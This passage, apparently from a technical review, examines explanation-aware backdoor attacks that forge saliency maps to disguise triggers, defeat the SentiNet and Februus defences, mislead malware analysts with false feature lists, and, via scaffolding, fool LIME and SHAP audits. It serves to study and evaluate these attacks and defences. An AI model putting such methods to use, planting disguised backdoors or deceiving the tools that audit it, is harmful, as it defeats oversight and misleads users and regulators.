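Suppose an attacker wants full disguise, with "automobile" as the target class, and sets $\lambda$ to 0.8. The training data include a photograph of a dog with the trigger in one corner. The wanted label is "automobile", and the wanted map is the original one, which highlights the dog's head. The following numbers are invented. A network with an ordinary backdoor has a prediction error of 0.01, but its map highlights the trigger and lies 1.2 away from the wanted map. A disguised network has a slightly larger prediction error of 0.02, and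 its map is only 0.1 away:

$$\text{ordinary: } 0.2 \times 0.01 + 0.8 \times 1.2 = 0.962 \qquad \text{disguised: } 0.2 \times 0.02 + 0.8 \times 0.1 = 0.084$$

Training therefore strongly favours the disguised network. Its prediction error is only slightly higher than the ordinary backdoor's, 0.02 instead of 0.01, which means that it assigns "automobile" a probability of 98% instead of 99%. If $\lambda$ were zero, the explanation would not count and the ordinary backdoor would have the lower loss. With these numbers, the disguised network has the lower loss for any $\lambda$ above about 0.009.

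### Why training needs a smooth network

Fine-tuning relies on gradient descent, which works out how the loss would change if each weight changed slightly and then moves the weights in the direction that lowers it. The input gradient is itself a derivative of the class score, taken with respect to the pixels. To find out how the weights affect this explanation, training has to differentiate a second time, with respect to the weights. Leaving aside the absolute value in the explanation, this gives

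$$\frac{\partial h(x;\theta)}{\partial \theta} = \frac{\partial^2 f_\theta(x)}{\partial x\, \partial \theta}$$

ReLU is a problem here because its slope is 0 for negative inputs and 1 for positive ones, so its second derivative is zero everywhere except at the kink, where it does not exist. For example, raising a neuron's input from −0.01 to 0.01 would switch the neuron on and could change the explanation considerably, but the second derivative at −0.01 does not reflect this change.

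Noppel and colleagues therefore replace ReLU during fine-tuning with softplus, whose slope rises gradually from 0 to 1:

$$\text{softplus}(x) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\big(1 + e^{\beta x}\big)$$

Dombrowski and colleagues had proposed the same replacement to protect explanations, but here it helps an attacker forge them. Noppel and colleagues put ReLU back after fine-tuning, and all their results come from the ReLU network, so the attacker can deliver exactly the architecture the client ordered.

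Grad-CAM also uses a gradient, so it needs the same treatment. The steps of relevance propagation are differentiable too. The objective works for any differentiable explanation method.

### Simple fooling

The main experiments used CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. The network was a ResNet20, a small convolutional network with 20 layers, which classified 91.9% of the test images correctly before the attack. For most of the attacks, the trigger was a white square with a black border in the bottom right corner. It measured 4 by 4 pixels, or 1.6% of the image. Noppel and colleagues attacked the input gradient, Grad-CAM and Relevance-CAM, and trained a separate network for each combination of attack, explanation method and distance measure.

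In the simple fooling experiment, the trigger had to make the explanation map show a square while the network still classified the image correctly. Accuracy on clean images stayed between 91.0% and 91.8%. On triggered images, it fell to between 88.4% and 89.3% for Grad-CAM and Relevance-CAM. For the input gradient, it fell further, to 87.0% when training used structural dissimilarity and 81.6% when it used mean squared error. A buyer who tested the network only on clean images would not see these drops.

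The forged maps clearly showed the square. For the input gradient, Noppel and colleagues print the map at the 95th percentile of distance from the target, so 95% of the maps came closer, and even this one shows a recognisable square.

An attacker can also use simple fooling to hide an attack that changes the prediction by other means. Noppel and colleagues added faint disturbances to photographs of dogs to make the network classify them as cats, and used the trigger to control the Grad-CAM map. The disturbance alone succeeded for 70.3% of the photographs. Adding the trigger afterwards reduced this to 65.7%, but the rate rose to 68.3% when they computed the disturbance with the trigger already in place. They omitted a thorough evaluation of the combination for lack of space, and noted that an attacker who can plant a backdoor can just as well make it change the prediction directly.

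### Red herrings

In the red herring experiments, the trigger also had to change the prediction to "automobile". When the false map was the same square as before, the results were better for the attacker than in simple fooling. The figures below are for networks trained with the mean squared error.

| Explanation method | Simple fooling: accuracy with trigger | Simple fooling: distance from the square | Red herring: attack success rate | Red herring: distance from the square |
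|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 81.6% | 0.120 | 100% | 0.031 |
| Grad-CAM | 89.3% | 0.043 | 100% | 0.029 |
| Relevance-CAM | 88.8% | 0.057 | 100% | 0.029 |

Controlling both the prediction and the explanation was thus easier than controlling the explanation alone. A likely reason is that in simple fooling, the network must still tell ten classes apart on triggered images while its explanation ignores the object. In a red herring attack, the network labels every triggered image "automobile", so it doesn't need to recognize the object.

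Noppel and colleagues acknowledge that an analyst would notice a bright square offered as the explanation for classifying a dog as an automobile, so they tried two other false maps. One was a blurry random pattern, meant to make the analyst think the explanation method had failed and set the image aside. The attack success rate was again 100%, and for Grad-CAM and Relevance-CAM the distance from the intended map was at most 0.001. The pattern suited these methods because the researchers drew it on an 8 by 8 grid and stretched it to the size of the image, which is also how the two methods produce their maps on this network. The sharp edges of the square do not fit such a grid, which probably explains why its distance never fell much below 0.03. The random pattern's weakness is that it is the same for every triggered image, so an analyst who compared two of them would see it twice.

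The other false map was an inverted version of the original, in which unimportant regions appeared important, so the target map differed from image to image. The attack success rate was at least 99.4%. The input gradient came closest to its target by mean squared error (1.04, against 1.15 for Grad-CAM and 1.16 for Relevance-CAM), but was by far the furthest from it by structural dissimilarity (0.50, against 0.10 and 0.14). Consistent with the structural dissimilarity scores, the researchers found on inspecting the maps that the attack worked well for Grad-CAM and Relevance-CAM but did not reliably invert the input gradient. They attribute the large squared errors to the large area that an inverted map changes.

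An exact inversion would look strange on a photograph. Noppel and colleagues suggest that inversion is more useful for other kinds of data, where an analyst reads only a short list of the most important features and would not see that the rest of the ranking is reversed.

### Full disguise

The table shows how close the fine-tuned networks came to full disguise, again with "automobile" as the target class. Both distances are between the fine-tuned network's map and the original network's map of the clean image.

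| Explanation method | Distance measure | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate | Distance without trigger | Distance with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | Mean squared error | 91.6% | 100% | 0.393 | 0.612 |
| Grad-CAM | Mean squared error | 91.3% | 99.9% | 0.071 | 0.113 |
| Relevance-CAM | Mean squared error | 90.9% | 99.8% | 0.082 | 0.121 |
| Input gradient | Structural dissimilarity | 91.9% | 100% | 0.140 | 0.197 |
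| Grad-CAM | Structural dissimilarity | 91.2% | 99.9% | 0.037 | 0.082 |
| Relevance-CAM | Structural dissimilarity | 91.1% | 100% | 0.058 | 0.111 |

The backdoor worked on at least 99.8% of triggered images, and accuracy on clean images fell by at most one percentage point. A buyer whose contract sets a minimum accuracy would hardly notice this loss. The accuracy figures come with no measure of variation across repeated training runs, so differences of a few tenths of a point between rows mean little.

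The squared errors are easier to read with a reference point. Noppel and colleagues rescale each map to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 before comparing it with another. For two such maps with correlation $\rho$, the mean squared error is

$$\text{MSE} = 2\,(1 - \rho)$$

Two unrelated Grad-CAM maps would therefore be about 2 apart. The 0.113 in the table corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.94 between the disguised map and the original, and the figure for Relevance-CAM is almost the same.

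The input gradient was again the hardest to control. Its maps differed from the originals even on clean images, although harmless further training might also cause some of this difference. Noppel and colleagues judge that the disguised gradient maps still look very similar to the originals. In their examples, the trigger does not stand out, which matters more to the attacker than an exact match.

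Noppel and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the appearance of gradient maps, which consist of many isolated bright points and do not easily form large continuous regions. The number of values to control probably matters too, since on these images a Grad-CAM map comes from a grid of 64 cells, while a gradient map has 1,024 pixels. Fang and Choromanska had the same trouble on larger images. The input gradient had the lowest success rates in their experiments, and they had to shrink the gradient maps during training because the full-size maps were too hard to optimise.

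In practice, fine-tuning finds a network with false Grad-CAM maps more easily than one with false input-gradient maps. One might expect the opposite from the theorem by Anders and colleagues, which covers the input gradient but not Grad-CAM.

Explanations are also easier to forge close to the trigger. Noppel divided the images into quarters and tracked an attack on Grad-CAM during the first 500 steps of fine-tuning, averaging over four runs, each with the trigger in a different corner. The explanation matched the target map first in the quarter containing the trigger and last in the opposite quarter. This probably helps full disguise, which mainly has to remove the highlight from the trigger.

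### Several triggers and a second dataset

One network can hold several backdoors of this kind. Noppel and colleagues trained networks with four triggers (a pink square, a green triangle, a red circle and a blue cross), each of which produced its own shape in the map and left the prediction unchanged. The objective stays the same, but each trigger has its own target explanation. Clean accuracy was between 91.2% and 91.9%. With one exception, accuracy with a trigger was between 84.6% and 88.8%.

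The exception was the network that trained on structural dissimilarity to forge the input gradient. Its maps for triggered images had a structural dissimilarity of about 0.5 from the wanted shapes, which corresponds to no structural similarity. Yet it classified about 91% of triggered images correctly, the highest accuracy of all, and its maps for clean images were unusually close to the originals. The fine-tuning had apparently left the explanations mostly unchanged, so the network lost little accuracy. Noppel and colleagues write that the attack with several triggers works "nearly flawlessly", which fits the example maps they print but not this network.

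They repeated the attacks with a single trigger on 40-by-40-pixel photographs of German traffic signs in 43 classes. The original network classified 98.4% of the test images correctly. The target class was the 30 km/h speed limit.

| Attack | Clean accuracy | Result with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Simple fooling | 97.6% to 98.5% | 96.1% to 98.1% accuracy |
| Red herring | 95.9% to 97.7% | At least 99.9% attack success |
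| Full disguise | 96.6% to 97.8% | 100% attack success |

Full disguise hid the backdoor from Grad-CAM and Relevance-CAM even better than on CIFAR-10, with mean squared errors of 0.034 and 0.041. The input gradient was again much further from its target, with an error of 0.446. With structural dissimilarity, simple fooling of the input gradient failed as it had with four triggers. The distance from the target square was 0.497, and accuracy barely fell.

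The small drop in accuracy on clean signs was a large relative increase in errors. The original network, at 98.4% accuracy, misclassified 1.6% of signs. After full disguise it misclassified between 2.2% and 3.4%, at worst about twice as many. A client who only requires 95% accuracy would still accept every one of these networks.

### How far the results reach

Both image datasets are small by current standards, and so is the network. Noppel and colleagues chose CIFAR-10 deliberately, arguing that small images are a harder test because the explanation has the same resolution as the image and any flaw is easy to see. But Fang and Choromanska found high-resolution maps harder to train on, which suggests the opposite, at least for the input gradient. They also showed that simple fooling works on images of 224 by 224 pixels and on three larger networks. In their image experiments, Noppel and colleagues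 tested red herrings and full disguise only on the small images and only with ResNet20.

Noppel expects the attacks to carry over to other architectures with slight changes. The evidence includes student projects that planted explanation-aware backdoors against two explanation methods for transformers, a more recent type of network, but Noppel calls these results preliminary. A case study in the 2023 paper applies a red herring to a malware classifier, so the method is not limited to images.

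All the triggers in the image experiments were patches with a fixed appearance. The objective allows other triggers, and Fang and Choromanska's photo filter and moiré pattern suggest that a patch is not essential. But they used these triggers only to change the explanation, so it is uncertain how well such triggers would work for full disguise.

The experiments also measure the distance between maps, not analysts' reactions. Noppel calls for user studies on whether forged explanations deceive people, and points out that the assumptions behind structural similarity fit natural images better than saliency maps. The lack of user studies matters most for the square and the random pattern, which show that the attacker has control but might make an analyst suspicious. It matters less for full disguise, because the target is a map that the original network would have produced.

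The strongest assumption is that the attacker fully controls training. The attacker chooses the loss and the training data, has the original network to compute the target explanation maps, and knows which explanation method the analyst will use. In these experiments, half of the training images carried the trigger. Someone who only supplies images could not use this objective, because an ordinary training loss depends only on the network's predictions, not its explanations.

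## Tests on two trigger detectors and a malware classifier

Two published defences, SentiNet and Februus, use Grad-CAM saliency maps to find triggers automatically, so Noppel and colleagues used them to test full disguise. SentiNet rejects inputs that seem to contain a trigger, and Februus cuts the suspicious region out of the image and fills the hole. The researchers also attacked an Android malware classifier, where the explanation is a list of features for a malware analyst to read.

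How much a defender loses to full disguise depends on how well saliency maps reveal ordinary triggers, and the evidence on that is mixed.

### Ordinary triggers in convolutional networks

In *What Do You See?*, Lin, Lee and Celik (2020) used backdoor triggers to evaluate explanation methods. An experimenter knows that an ordinary backdoor's trigger decides the prediction, and so can check whether an explanation highlights the trigger. Most photographs don't allow this check, because nobody knows for certain which pixels the network relied on.

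Lin and colleagues planted ordinary backdoors in 36 ImageNet classifiers with three convolutional architectures (VGG16, ResNet50 and AlexNet). Half of the networks had a single trigger, a grey square 20, 40 or 60 pixels wide, placed either in the bottom right corner or at a random position. The other half had eight target labels each, with triggers that differed in colour, shape or texture. For each network, the researchers computed maps for 100 test images with seven explanation methods and drew a box around the highlighted region. They then took two main measurements:

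- The overlap is the area that the box shares with the true trigger, divided by the total area that the two cover together. A perfect match scores 1.
- The recovery rate shows whether the box contains what matters. Lin and colleagues replaced everything inside the box with the pixels of the original image and counted how often the network returned to the correct class.

The table averages their results over the six single-trigger networks of each architecture, with the overlap first and the recovery rate second.

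| Network | Input gradient | Grad-CAM | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 0.43 / 68% | 0.26 / 39% | 0.44 / 81% |
| ResNet50 | 0.38 / 67% | 0.45 / 88% | 0.44 / 85% |
| AlexNet | 0.59 / 87% | 0.23 / 52% | 0.42 / 79% |

The recovery rate is more useful here than the overlap, because a defender who wants to remove a trigger can tolerate a region that is too large. The overlaps are low, but the measure heavily penalizes oversized regions. A box 40 pixels wide that contains a whole 20-pixel trigger scores only 0.25. On the ResNet50 with a 20-pixel trigger in the corner, Grad-CAM had an overlap of 0.16, yet replacing the region restored the correct class every time.

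By that measure, Grad-CAM works well on ResNet50 but is unreliable on the other two architectures. Its worst result was a 13% recovery rate on VGG16 with a 40-pixel trigger in the corner. Lin and colleagues found that on VGG16 and AlexNet, Grad-CAM highlighted only a small region inside the trigger, and the rest of the trigger was enough to keep the backdoor active.

LIME was more consistent, and it had the best recovery rate for 14 of the 18 networks with eight target labels. Its average recovery rate on the single-trigger networks fell from 94% for 20-pixel square triggers to 67% for 60-pixel ones. Lin and colleagues conclude that only LIME can uncover an entire trigger. It did so on individual images, but its average overlap on the single-trigger networks (0.43) was slightly below that of the input gradient (0.46).

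Using the trigger as the right answer is also open to question. In *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024) argue that a fair test of explanations should leave the model's behaviour unchanged, use inputs like those the model trained on, have a verifiable right answer, and use a measure that responds when the explanation gets worse. Backdoors suit these conditions well, because a backdoored network has already seen triggered images in training. But they object that Lin's design does not guarantee that the trigger alone changes the prediction. If another part of the image contributes, a map that highlights that part is not entirely wrong. Yang and colleagues' own benchmark, BackX, also plants a backdoor, then replaces the pixels of the triggered image that the explanation marks as important with clean ones.

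Even so, some of the failures are hard to excuse. In one of Lin's examples, a yellow square made a network classify a photograph of a harvester as a tench (a kind of fish), but the map highlighted the hay instead of the square.

Noppel and colleagues got much clearer maps from their ordinary backdoor in a ResNet20, probably in part because the attacker controlled training and the trigger was small and always in the same corner. Their results therefore show how disguising a backdoor affects a defence that works well against ordinary backdoors. On some other networks, the same defence would have worked less well even against ordinary backdoors, so disguise could not have weakened it as much.

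### Vision transformers

A vision transformer divides an image into square patches. In each layer it computes attention weights, which set how much each patch draws on every other patch. Researchers can plot these weights as an attention map, which serves much the same purpose as a saliency map.

*Backdoor Attacks on Vision Transformers* (Subramanya, Saha and colleagues, 2022) reports that explanation methods highlight the trigger effectively on transformers but not on convolutional networks. *A Closer Look at Robustness of Vision Transformers to Backdoor* (Subramanya, 2024) compares several architectures and reports the same contrast. It also found that the vision transformer was the least robust to backdoors of the architectures compared.

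The contrast does not hold for convolutional networks in general. It fits Grad-CAM's results on VGG16, but not those on ResNet50 or on Noppel and colleagues' ResNet20.

Subramanya and colleagues used their finding to build a defence, which puts a black patch over the part of an image that receives the most attention before the network classifies it. Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *PASTA*, tested this defence against an ordinary backdoor and against their own attack, which tries to keep the trigger out of the attention map. The table gives attack success rates before and after blocking.

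| Images | Ordinary backdoor | PASTA, trigger in one patch | PASTA, trigger in ten patches, after blocking |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ten classes | 99.8% → 11.8% | 98.7% → 57.4% | 100% |
| ImageNet, all classes | 99.9% → 3.0% | 99.6% → 96.5% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | 99.7% → 33.6% | 99.9% → 61.5% | 100% |
| CIFAR-100 | 97.8% → 1.6% | 100% → 55.6% | 100% |

Blocking worked well against the ordinary backdoor, though on CIFAR-100 it also cut accuracy on clean images from 85.3% to 65.9%. It was much less effective against most of the other attacks tested. One of them, DBIA, uses a trigger 48 pixels wide, nine times the area of a patch, and still succeeded on every image.

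PASTA trains the network and the trigger together. The objective rewards correct answers on clean images and the attacker's answer on triggered ones. It also penalises any visible change to the image, and any difference between the attention maps of an image with and without the trigger. This resembles full disguise, but Noppel and colleagues tie the explanation to that of a network trained without a backdoor, while PASTA only requires the backdoored network's two maps to match each other. Its maps of clean images may therefore differ from those of a network without a backdoor.

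On the large photographs in ImageNet, PASTA's trigger changed the attention map less than the ordinary backdoor's did, by a distance of 0.37 compared with 2.69. On CIFAR-10, it changed the map more, by 1.10 compared with 0.62. Liu and colleagues count PASTA as best in 11 of 16 comparisons. Its accuracy on clean ImageNet photographs was 73.4%, compared with 77.3% for a network without a backdoor.

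With the trigger in one patch, blocking still stopped around 40% of the attacks on three of the four datasets, so the trigger was not fully hidden. A transformer often responds to a trigger in a patch where it never appeared during training, and PASTA strengthens this tendency by training with the trigger in several places. The attacker can then use ten copies of the trigger to defeat a defence that can cover only one spot.

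Liu and colleagues describe an earlier attack, AIBA, that does not need such repetition. It places the trigger in the part of the image that the network attends to anyway, where a highlight looks normal.

Liu and colleagues measured attention maps only. Their results therefore leave open whether Grad-CAM or the input gradient would still reveal PASTA's trigger.

Some triggers are also harder to see in attention maps even when the attacker has not deliberately disguised them. A transformer computes several sets of attention weights in parallel, called heads, and the detection method in *DetectViT* (November 2026) compares them. The paper reports that a conspicuous local trigger draws all the heads to the same spot, while a faint pattern spread over the whole image does so only partly. Averaging over all heads could hide this partial effect. *How ViT Backdoors Affect Post-Hoc Explanations*,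 by Neuer, Noppel and Wressnegger, also considers defences that rely on explanations. Noppel's home page lists it for the RAID security conference in October 2026.

### SentiNet

Chou, Tramèr and Pellegrino proposed SentiNet in 2018. It examines every input while the classifier is in use and assumes that the defender has a set of images known to be clean. It works in four steps:

1. It divides the image into segments and classifies each segment separately. The classes with the highest confidence join the network's actual prediction on a list of candidates.
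2. It computes a Grad-CAM map for every candidate class and keeps the pixels that score at least 15% of the maximum. From these maps it derives a mask and cuts out the matching region of the image as the suspected trigger. It also makes a control patch of the same shape, filled with random noise.
3. It pastes the suspected trigger onto the clean images and counts how often the prediction changes. It then pastes the control patch onto the same images and records the network's average confidence.
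4. It compares these two numbers with the values that normal inputs produce and rejects the input if they are unusual.

The control patch is needed because any large patch can change a prediction by covering the object. If the noise leaves the network confident but the cut-out region changes most predictions, the region's content is responsible.

Suppose a photograph of a dog has the trigger in one corner and the network classifies it as an automobile. With an ordinary backdoor, Grad-CAM highlights the corner, so the region SentiNet cuts out contains the trigger. When SentiNet pastes this region onto photographs of birds and ships, the network classifies them as automobiles too, and SentiNet rejects the input. With full disguise, Grad-CAM highlights the dog's head instead. Pasting the head onto the other photographs doesn't make the network classify them as automobiles, so SentiNet accepts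 the input.

Noppel and colleagues ran this test on CIFAR-10 with the same kind of network as before. The table shows their results at the 15% threshold, with one column for each of the two distance measures they used to train the disguise.

| Measurement | Ordinary backdoor | Full disguise, mean squared error | Full disguise, structural dissimilarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap between mask and trigger | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.009 |
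| Distance between triggered and clean inputs | 0.833 | 0.450 | 0.424 |
| Accuracy in telling them apart | 99.4% | 61.2% | 65.0% |

The overlap shows that the second step fails. The mask almost never touches the trigger, so the later steps test the wrong part of the image. Raising the threshold to as much as 55% never brought the overlap with a disguised trigger above 0.009.

The other two rows concern the pair of numbers from the third step. The distance is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which measures how far apart two distributions are. With natural logarithms it cannot exceed

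$$\sqrt{\ln 2} \approx 0.833$$

which is the value for the ordinary backdoor. Triggered and clean inputs then produced completely separate results. With full disguise, the two groups overlapped substantially.

For the last row, Noppel and colleagues trained a support vector machine, a standard classifier, to separate triggered inputs from clean ones using the two numbers. Across five thresholds and both versions of the disguise, its accuracy was between 56.2% and 65.0%, compared with 50% for guessing. Triggered inputs may therefore still be slightly detectable despite the disguise. The evidence is weak, though, because the test used only 80 of the 400 data points and results at neighbouring thresholds are not independent.

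This classifier also had the advantage of learning from labelled examples of triggered inputs, whereas SentiNet's defender does not know the trigger and can only look for anomalies. A real deployment would probably separate the two groups less well than these figures suggest.

In another respect, the test favoured the attacker, who knew that the defence relied on Grad-CAM and trained the network against that method. The result does not show how SentiNet would perform with an explanation method the attacker had not anticipated.

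### Februus

Februus, which Doan, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe published in 2019, repairs inputs instead of rejecting them. It computes a Grad-CAM map and cuts out the region that scores above a threshold, which removes the trigger if it lies within that region. A generative network trained to produce realistic image content then fills the hole, and the classifier receives only the repaired image.

Lowering the threshold removes a larger region, which is more likely to contain the whole trigger but also destroys more of the object. Removing only part of the trigger may not be enough, since in experiments by Lin and colleagues the leftover pixels sometimes still caused the wrong answer.

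Noppel and colleagues tested Februus on 2,500 randomly chosen CIFAR-10 images.

| Network | Clean accuracy, before → after | Attack success rate, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary backdoor | 92.5% → 85.6% | 100% → 6.3% |
| Full disguise, mean squared error | 91.4% → 84.0% | 99.9% → 99.9% |
| Full disguise, structural dissimilarity | 91.9% → 84.7% | 99.9% → 100% |

Februus stopped nearly all attacks that used the ordinary backdoor but almost none that used the disguised one. With full disguise, Grad-CAM highlights the object in the image, so Februus removes part of that object and leaves the trigger in place.

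Noppel and colleagues call the loss of accuracy slight, but at about seven percentage points it roughly doubles the number of errors on clean images. The loss applies to every input because Februus does not first decide whether an image is suspicious. It may be worth accepting for protection against an ordinary backdoor, but Februus gives no protection against a disguised one.

The ordinary backdoor serves as a control in both experiments. The defences worked against it on this network and these images, so their failure on the disguised network comes from the forged explanation and not from a poor set-up. The limits of the earlier image experiments, such as the small network, apply here too.

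### A red herring for malware analysts

The malware experiment uses a different kind of data, and its explanations are meant for a person. Drebin, an Android malware detector from 2014, describes each app by features it extracts without running the app, including the permissions the app requests, the system functions it calls and the web addresses it contains. Noppel and colleagues trained a small network on these features to label apps as malicious or benign. The explanation is the input gradient, which here ranks the app's features.

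The dataset contained 129,728 apps, of which 116,993 were benign and 12,735 malicious. The researchers trained and validated the network on apps from 2014 and tested it on apps from 2015 and 2016, which made up half of the dataset. This split reflects real use, where the network classifies apps newer than those it was trained on.

An attacker who adds a trigger to an app must not break the app. Noppel and colleagues used a set of ten web addresses as the trigger, because an app can contain an address that it never contacts. Drebin does not check whether an address exists.

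The attack was a red herring, trained with the same objective as in the image experiments. When the trigger was present, the network had to label malware as benign and give a false explanation. This explanation consisted of the ten features most common in benign apps. Noppel and colleagues chose ten because an analyst can easily examine that many. To compare two explanations $r_0$ and $r_1$, they calculated the share of top-ranked features that both have in common, with $k = 10$:

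$$\text{IS}(r_0, r_1) = \frac{|\text{Top}_k(r_0) \cap \text{Top}_k(r_1)|}{k}$$

Accuracy would be misleading here, because a program that called every app benign would be right about 90% of the time on the whole dataset. The researchers instead report precision (the share of flagged apps that are malicious), recall (the share of malicious apps that the network flags) and F1, which combines the two:

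$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

The figures for the backdoored network are averages over ten runs.

| Measurement | Original network | Backdoored network |
|---|---|---|
| F1, without trigger | 0.679 | 0.672 |
| Precision, without trigger | 65.9% | 57.4% |
| Recall, without trigger | 70.0% | 81.0% |
| Recall, malware with trigger | 70.2% | 0.0% |

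The backdoored network classified practically all malware with the trigger as benign (an attack success rate of 100% after rounding). The original network still detected 70.2% of the same apps, so the web addresses used as the trigger had no such effect without the backdoor.

The attack also falsified the explanations. On average, 99.9% of the top ten features for triggered malware were the ones the attacker had chosen. For apps without the trigger, 88.3% of the top ten matched the original network's list.

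The result is striking for the input gradient, which was the hardest method to control on images. The task was easier here because the attacker wanted the same ten features every time, and because the measure checks only whether a feature is in the top ten, not its exact score or rank.

### What a buyer of the malware classifier might notice

F1 hardly changed, so a buyer who checked only F1 would see nothing wrong, but recall rose and precision fell. For every 1,000 malicious apps, the original network would catch 700 and raise about 360 false alarms, while the backdoored network would catch 810 and raise about 600. An operator who tracked false alarms could notice an increase of two thirds, although the ten runs varied a good deal, with a standard deviation of nine percentage points for precision.

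In Noppel and colleagues' figures for apps without the trigger, precision fell and recall rose after fine-tuning, which means that the network labelled more apps as malicious than before. This does not fit their statement that the new networks favour the benign label because fine-tuning presents all triggered malware as benign. The reason for the shift is unclear, and a more careful attacker might be able to avoid it.

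### Why full disguise would not help here

Noppel and colleagues show the explanation for one malicious app with and without the trigger. Without it, the top features include permission to draw over other apps' windows, a request for the phone's location in the mobile network, and a command that runs other programs. With the trigger, they include ordinary features such as internet access and the app's entry in the phone's menu of programs. Three of the ten features appear in both lists, so the replacement was less complete for this app than one might expect from the average overlap of 99.9%.

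Under full disguise, the network would call the app benign and still present the first list, a contradiction that invites a closer look.

The same contradiction occurs with images, where a disguised network labels a picture "automobile" while its saliency map highlights a dog's head. But SentiNet and Februus don't compare the highlighted object with the label. They only look for a region that behaves like a trigger, and the dog's head does not. A person who saw the photograph would notice the error even without the saliency map. A malware analyst can't tell at a glance whether an app is malicious and so relies more on the list of features, which the attacker therefore has to make consistent with the label.

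The red-herring explanation also matters only if someone reads it. Analysts have most reason to examine apps that a detector has flagged, and the backdoored detector does not flag a triggered app. An ordinary backdoor might therefore be enough where nobody reviews benign verdicts. The forged explanation becomes useful when analysts spot-check those verdicts, or when another tool has raised suspicion about an app and an analyst wants to know why this detector classified it as benign.

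### How far the malware result carries

The original classifier was weak. It missed 30% of the malware in the test set, and a third of its alarms were false. Its results match earlier work on the same data, and Noppel and colleagues say they did not aim to improve on the state of the art. They also acknowledge that the dataset is old. Its malware dates from 2014 to 2016, so these results are weak evidence of how well a current detector would perform.

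The original network already missed 30% of malicious apps, so part of the attacker's success required no backdoor. Because that network performed poorly to begin with, it is also hard to judge how much the backdoor harmed clean performance. The same shift in precision might be much more noticeable in a strong detector with very few false alarms.

The trigger's effect depends less on the baseline. Recall on triggered malware fell from 70.2% to practically zero, and the image networks, which were accurate to begin with, were just as easy to backdoor. Nothing in the training objective requires a poor classifier. The attack has not been tested on detectors that also observe an app while it runs, and it might not work on them because an unused web address would not change the app's behaviour.

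Every triggered app gets the same false list, so an analyst who compared the lists for several of these apps might become suspicious, as with the fixed random pattern in the image experiments. The repetition is less suspicious here because the ten listed features are the most common ones among benign apps. The analyst would also need to know how much unmanipulated explanations normally vary before concluding anything from the match.

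## Models that deceive LIME and SHAP

LIME and SHAP compute their scores from a model's outputs on a set of queries, so an attacker who wants to forge the scores has to control those outputs. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues showed in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2019) that this can be easy, because many of the queries look unlike the inputs the model receives in normal use. A model that detects these queries can apply a different rule to them.

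### How the two methods query a model

LIME chooses the simple model $g$, usually a linear one, that best fits the answers for its altered copies:

$$\arg\min_{g}\ \sum_{x'} \big(f(x') - g(x')\big)^2\, \pi_x(x') + \Omega(g)$$

Here $f(x')$ is the model's output for the copy $x'$. The weight $\pi_x(x')$ gives more influence to copies close to the original input $x$, and $\Omega(g)$ penalises a $g$ that uses many features. Tabular data, such as loan applications, has no patches to grey out, so LIME adds random noise to each value separately.

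SHAP builds each copy by keeping some of the input's values and replacing the others with values from background records, such as the centres of ten clusters in the training data. It then measures how the model's answer changes when a copy keeps one more of the input's values. In practice, SHAP computes its scores with the same kind of weighted fit as LIME, using weights that depend only on how many values a copy keeps.

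Suppose a bank's model has three yes-or-no inputs: whether the applicant is a man, has a high income and pays high taxes. Among real applicants, income and taxes always match. The model approves every man and refuses every woman. SHAP explains the approval of a man with high income and high taxes, written (1, 1, 1), against a single background record, a woman with low income and low taxes, written (0, 0, 0). If $v(S)$ is the answer for the copy that keeps the values in $S$, the score for gender is

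$$\phi_g = \tfrac{1}{3}\big[v(g) - v(\varnothing)\big] + \tfrac{1}{6}\big[v(g,i) - v(i)\big] + \tfrac{1}{6}\big[v(g,t) - v(t)\big] + \tfrac{1}{3}\big[v(g,i,t) - v(i,t)\big]$$

The fractions come from the six possible orders for adding the three values. Gender comes first in two of these orders, second in two, and last in two. Changing the gender always changes this model's answer from 0 to 1, so every bracket equals 1. Gender therefore gets a score of 1 and income and taxes get 0, which is a correct explanation of the model's answer.

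Four of the eight copies match none of the bank's applicants. One is (0, 1, 0), a woman with a high income and low taxes. LIME's copies are even less realistic, since noise could turn (1, 1, 1) into (1.4, 0.3, 2.1), and no applicant has a gender value of 1.4.

Slack and colleagues found the same mismatch in real data. When they compressed criminal-justice records and LIME's copies of them into two dimensions, the copies were distributed very differently from the records. Images have this problem too. Noppel reports that covering parts of face photographs with black patches disproportionately increased "black hair" classifications.

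### A second rule for the queries

Slack and colleagues imagine a company that wants to use a discriminatory model and must let regulators query it. Their attack, which they call scaffolding, combines a biased rule $f$, a harmless rule $\psi$ and a detector that decides which rule answers:

$$e(x) = \begin{cases} f(x) & \text{if } x \text{ looks like real data} \\ \psi(x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

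To build the detector, the attacker alters copies of real records the way LIME or SHAP does, then trains an ordinary classifier to tell the altered copies from the originals. Slack and colleagues used a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees.

In the bank example, the harmless rule could approve anyone with a high income, and the detector could check whether income and taxes match. SHAP's eight queries then get these answers:

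| Values kept from the applicant | Copy (man, income, taxes) | Looks real? | Biased rule alone | Scaffolded model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0, 0) | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| Gender | (1, 0, 0) | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| Income | (0, 1, 0) | No | 0 | 1 |
| Taxes | (0, 0, 1) | No | 0 | 0 |
| Gender and income | (1, 1, 0) | No | 1 | 1 |
| Gender and taxes | (1, 0, 1) | No | 1 | 0 |
| Income and taxes | (0, 1, 1) | Yes | 0 | 0 |
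| All three | (1, 1, 1) | Yes | 1 | 1 |

The scores are now 2/3 for gender, 2/3 for income and −1/3 for taxes. Gender still decides every real application, but in the explanation it only ties with income. Its score stays above zero because the detector classifies half of SHAP's copies as real applicants, so they get the biased answer. With LIME, the detector could recognise almost every copy. The harmless rule would then answer those queries, and gender would score about zero.

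### How well the deception worked

Slack and colleagues tested the attack on three datasets, using 90% of each for training and 10% for testing:

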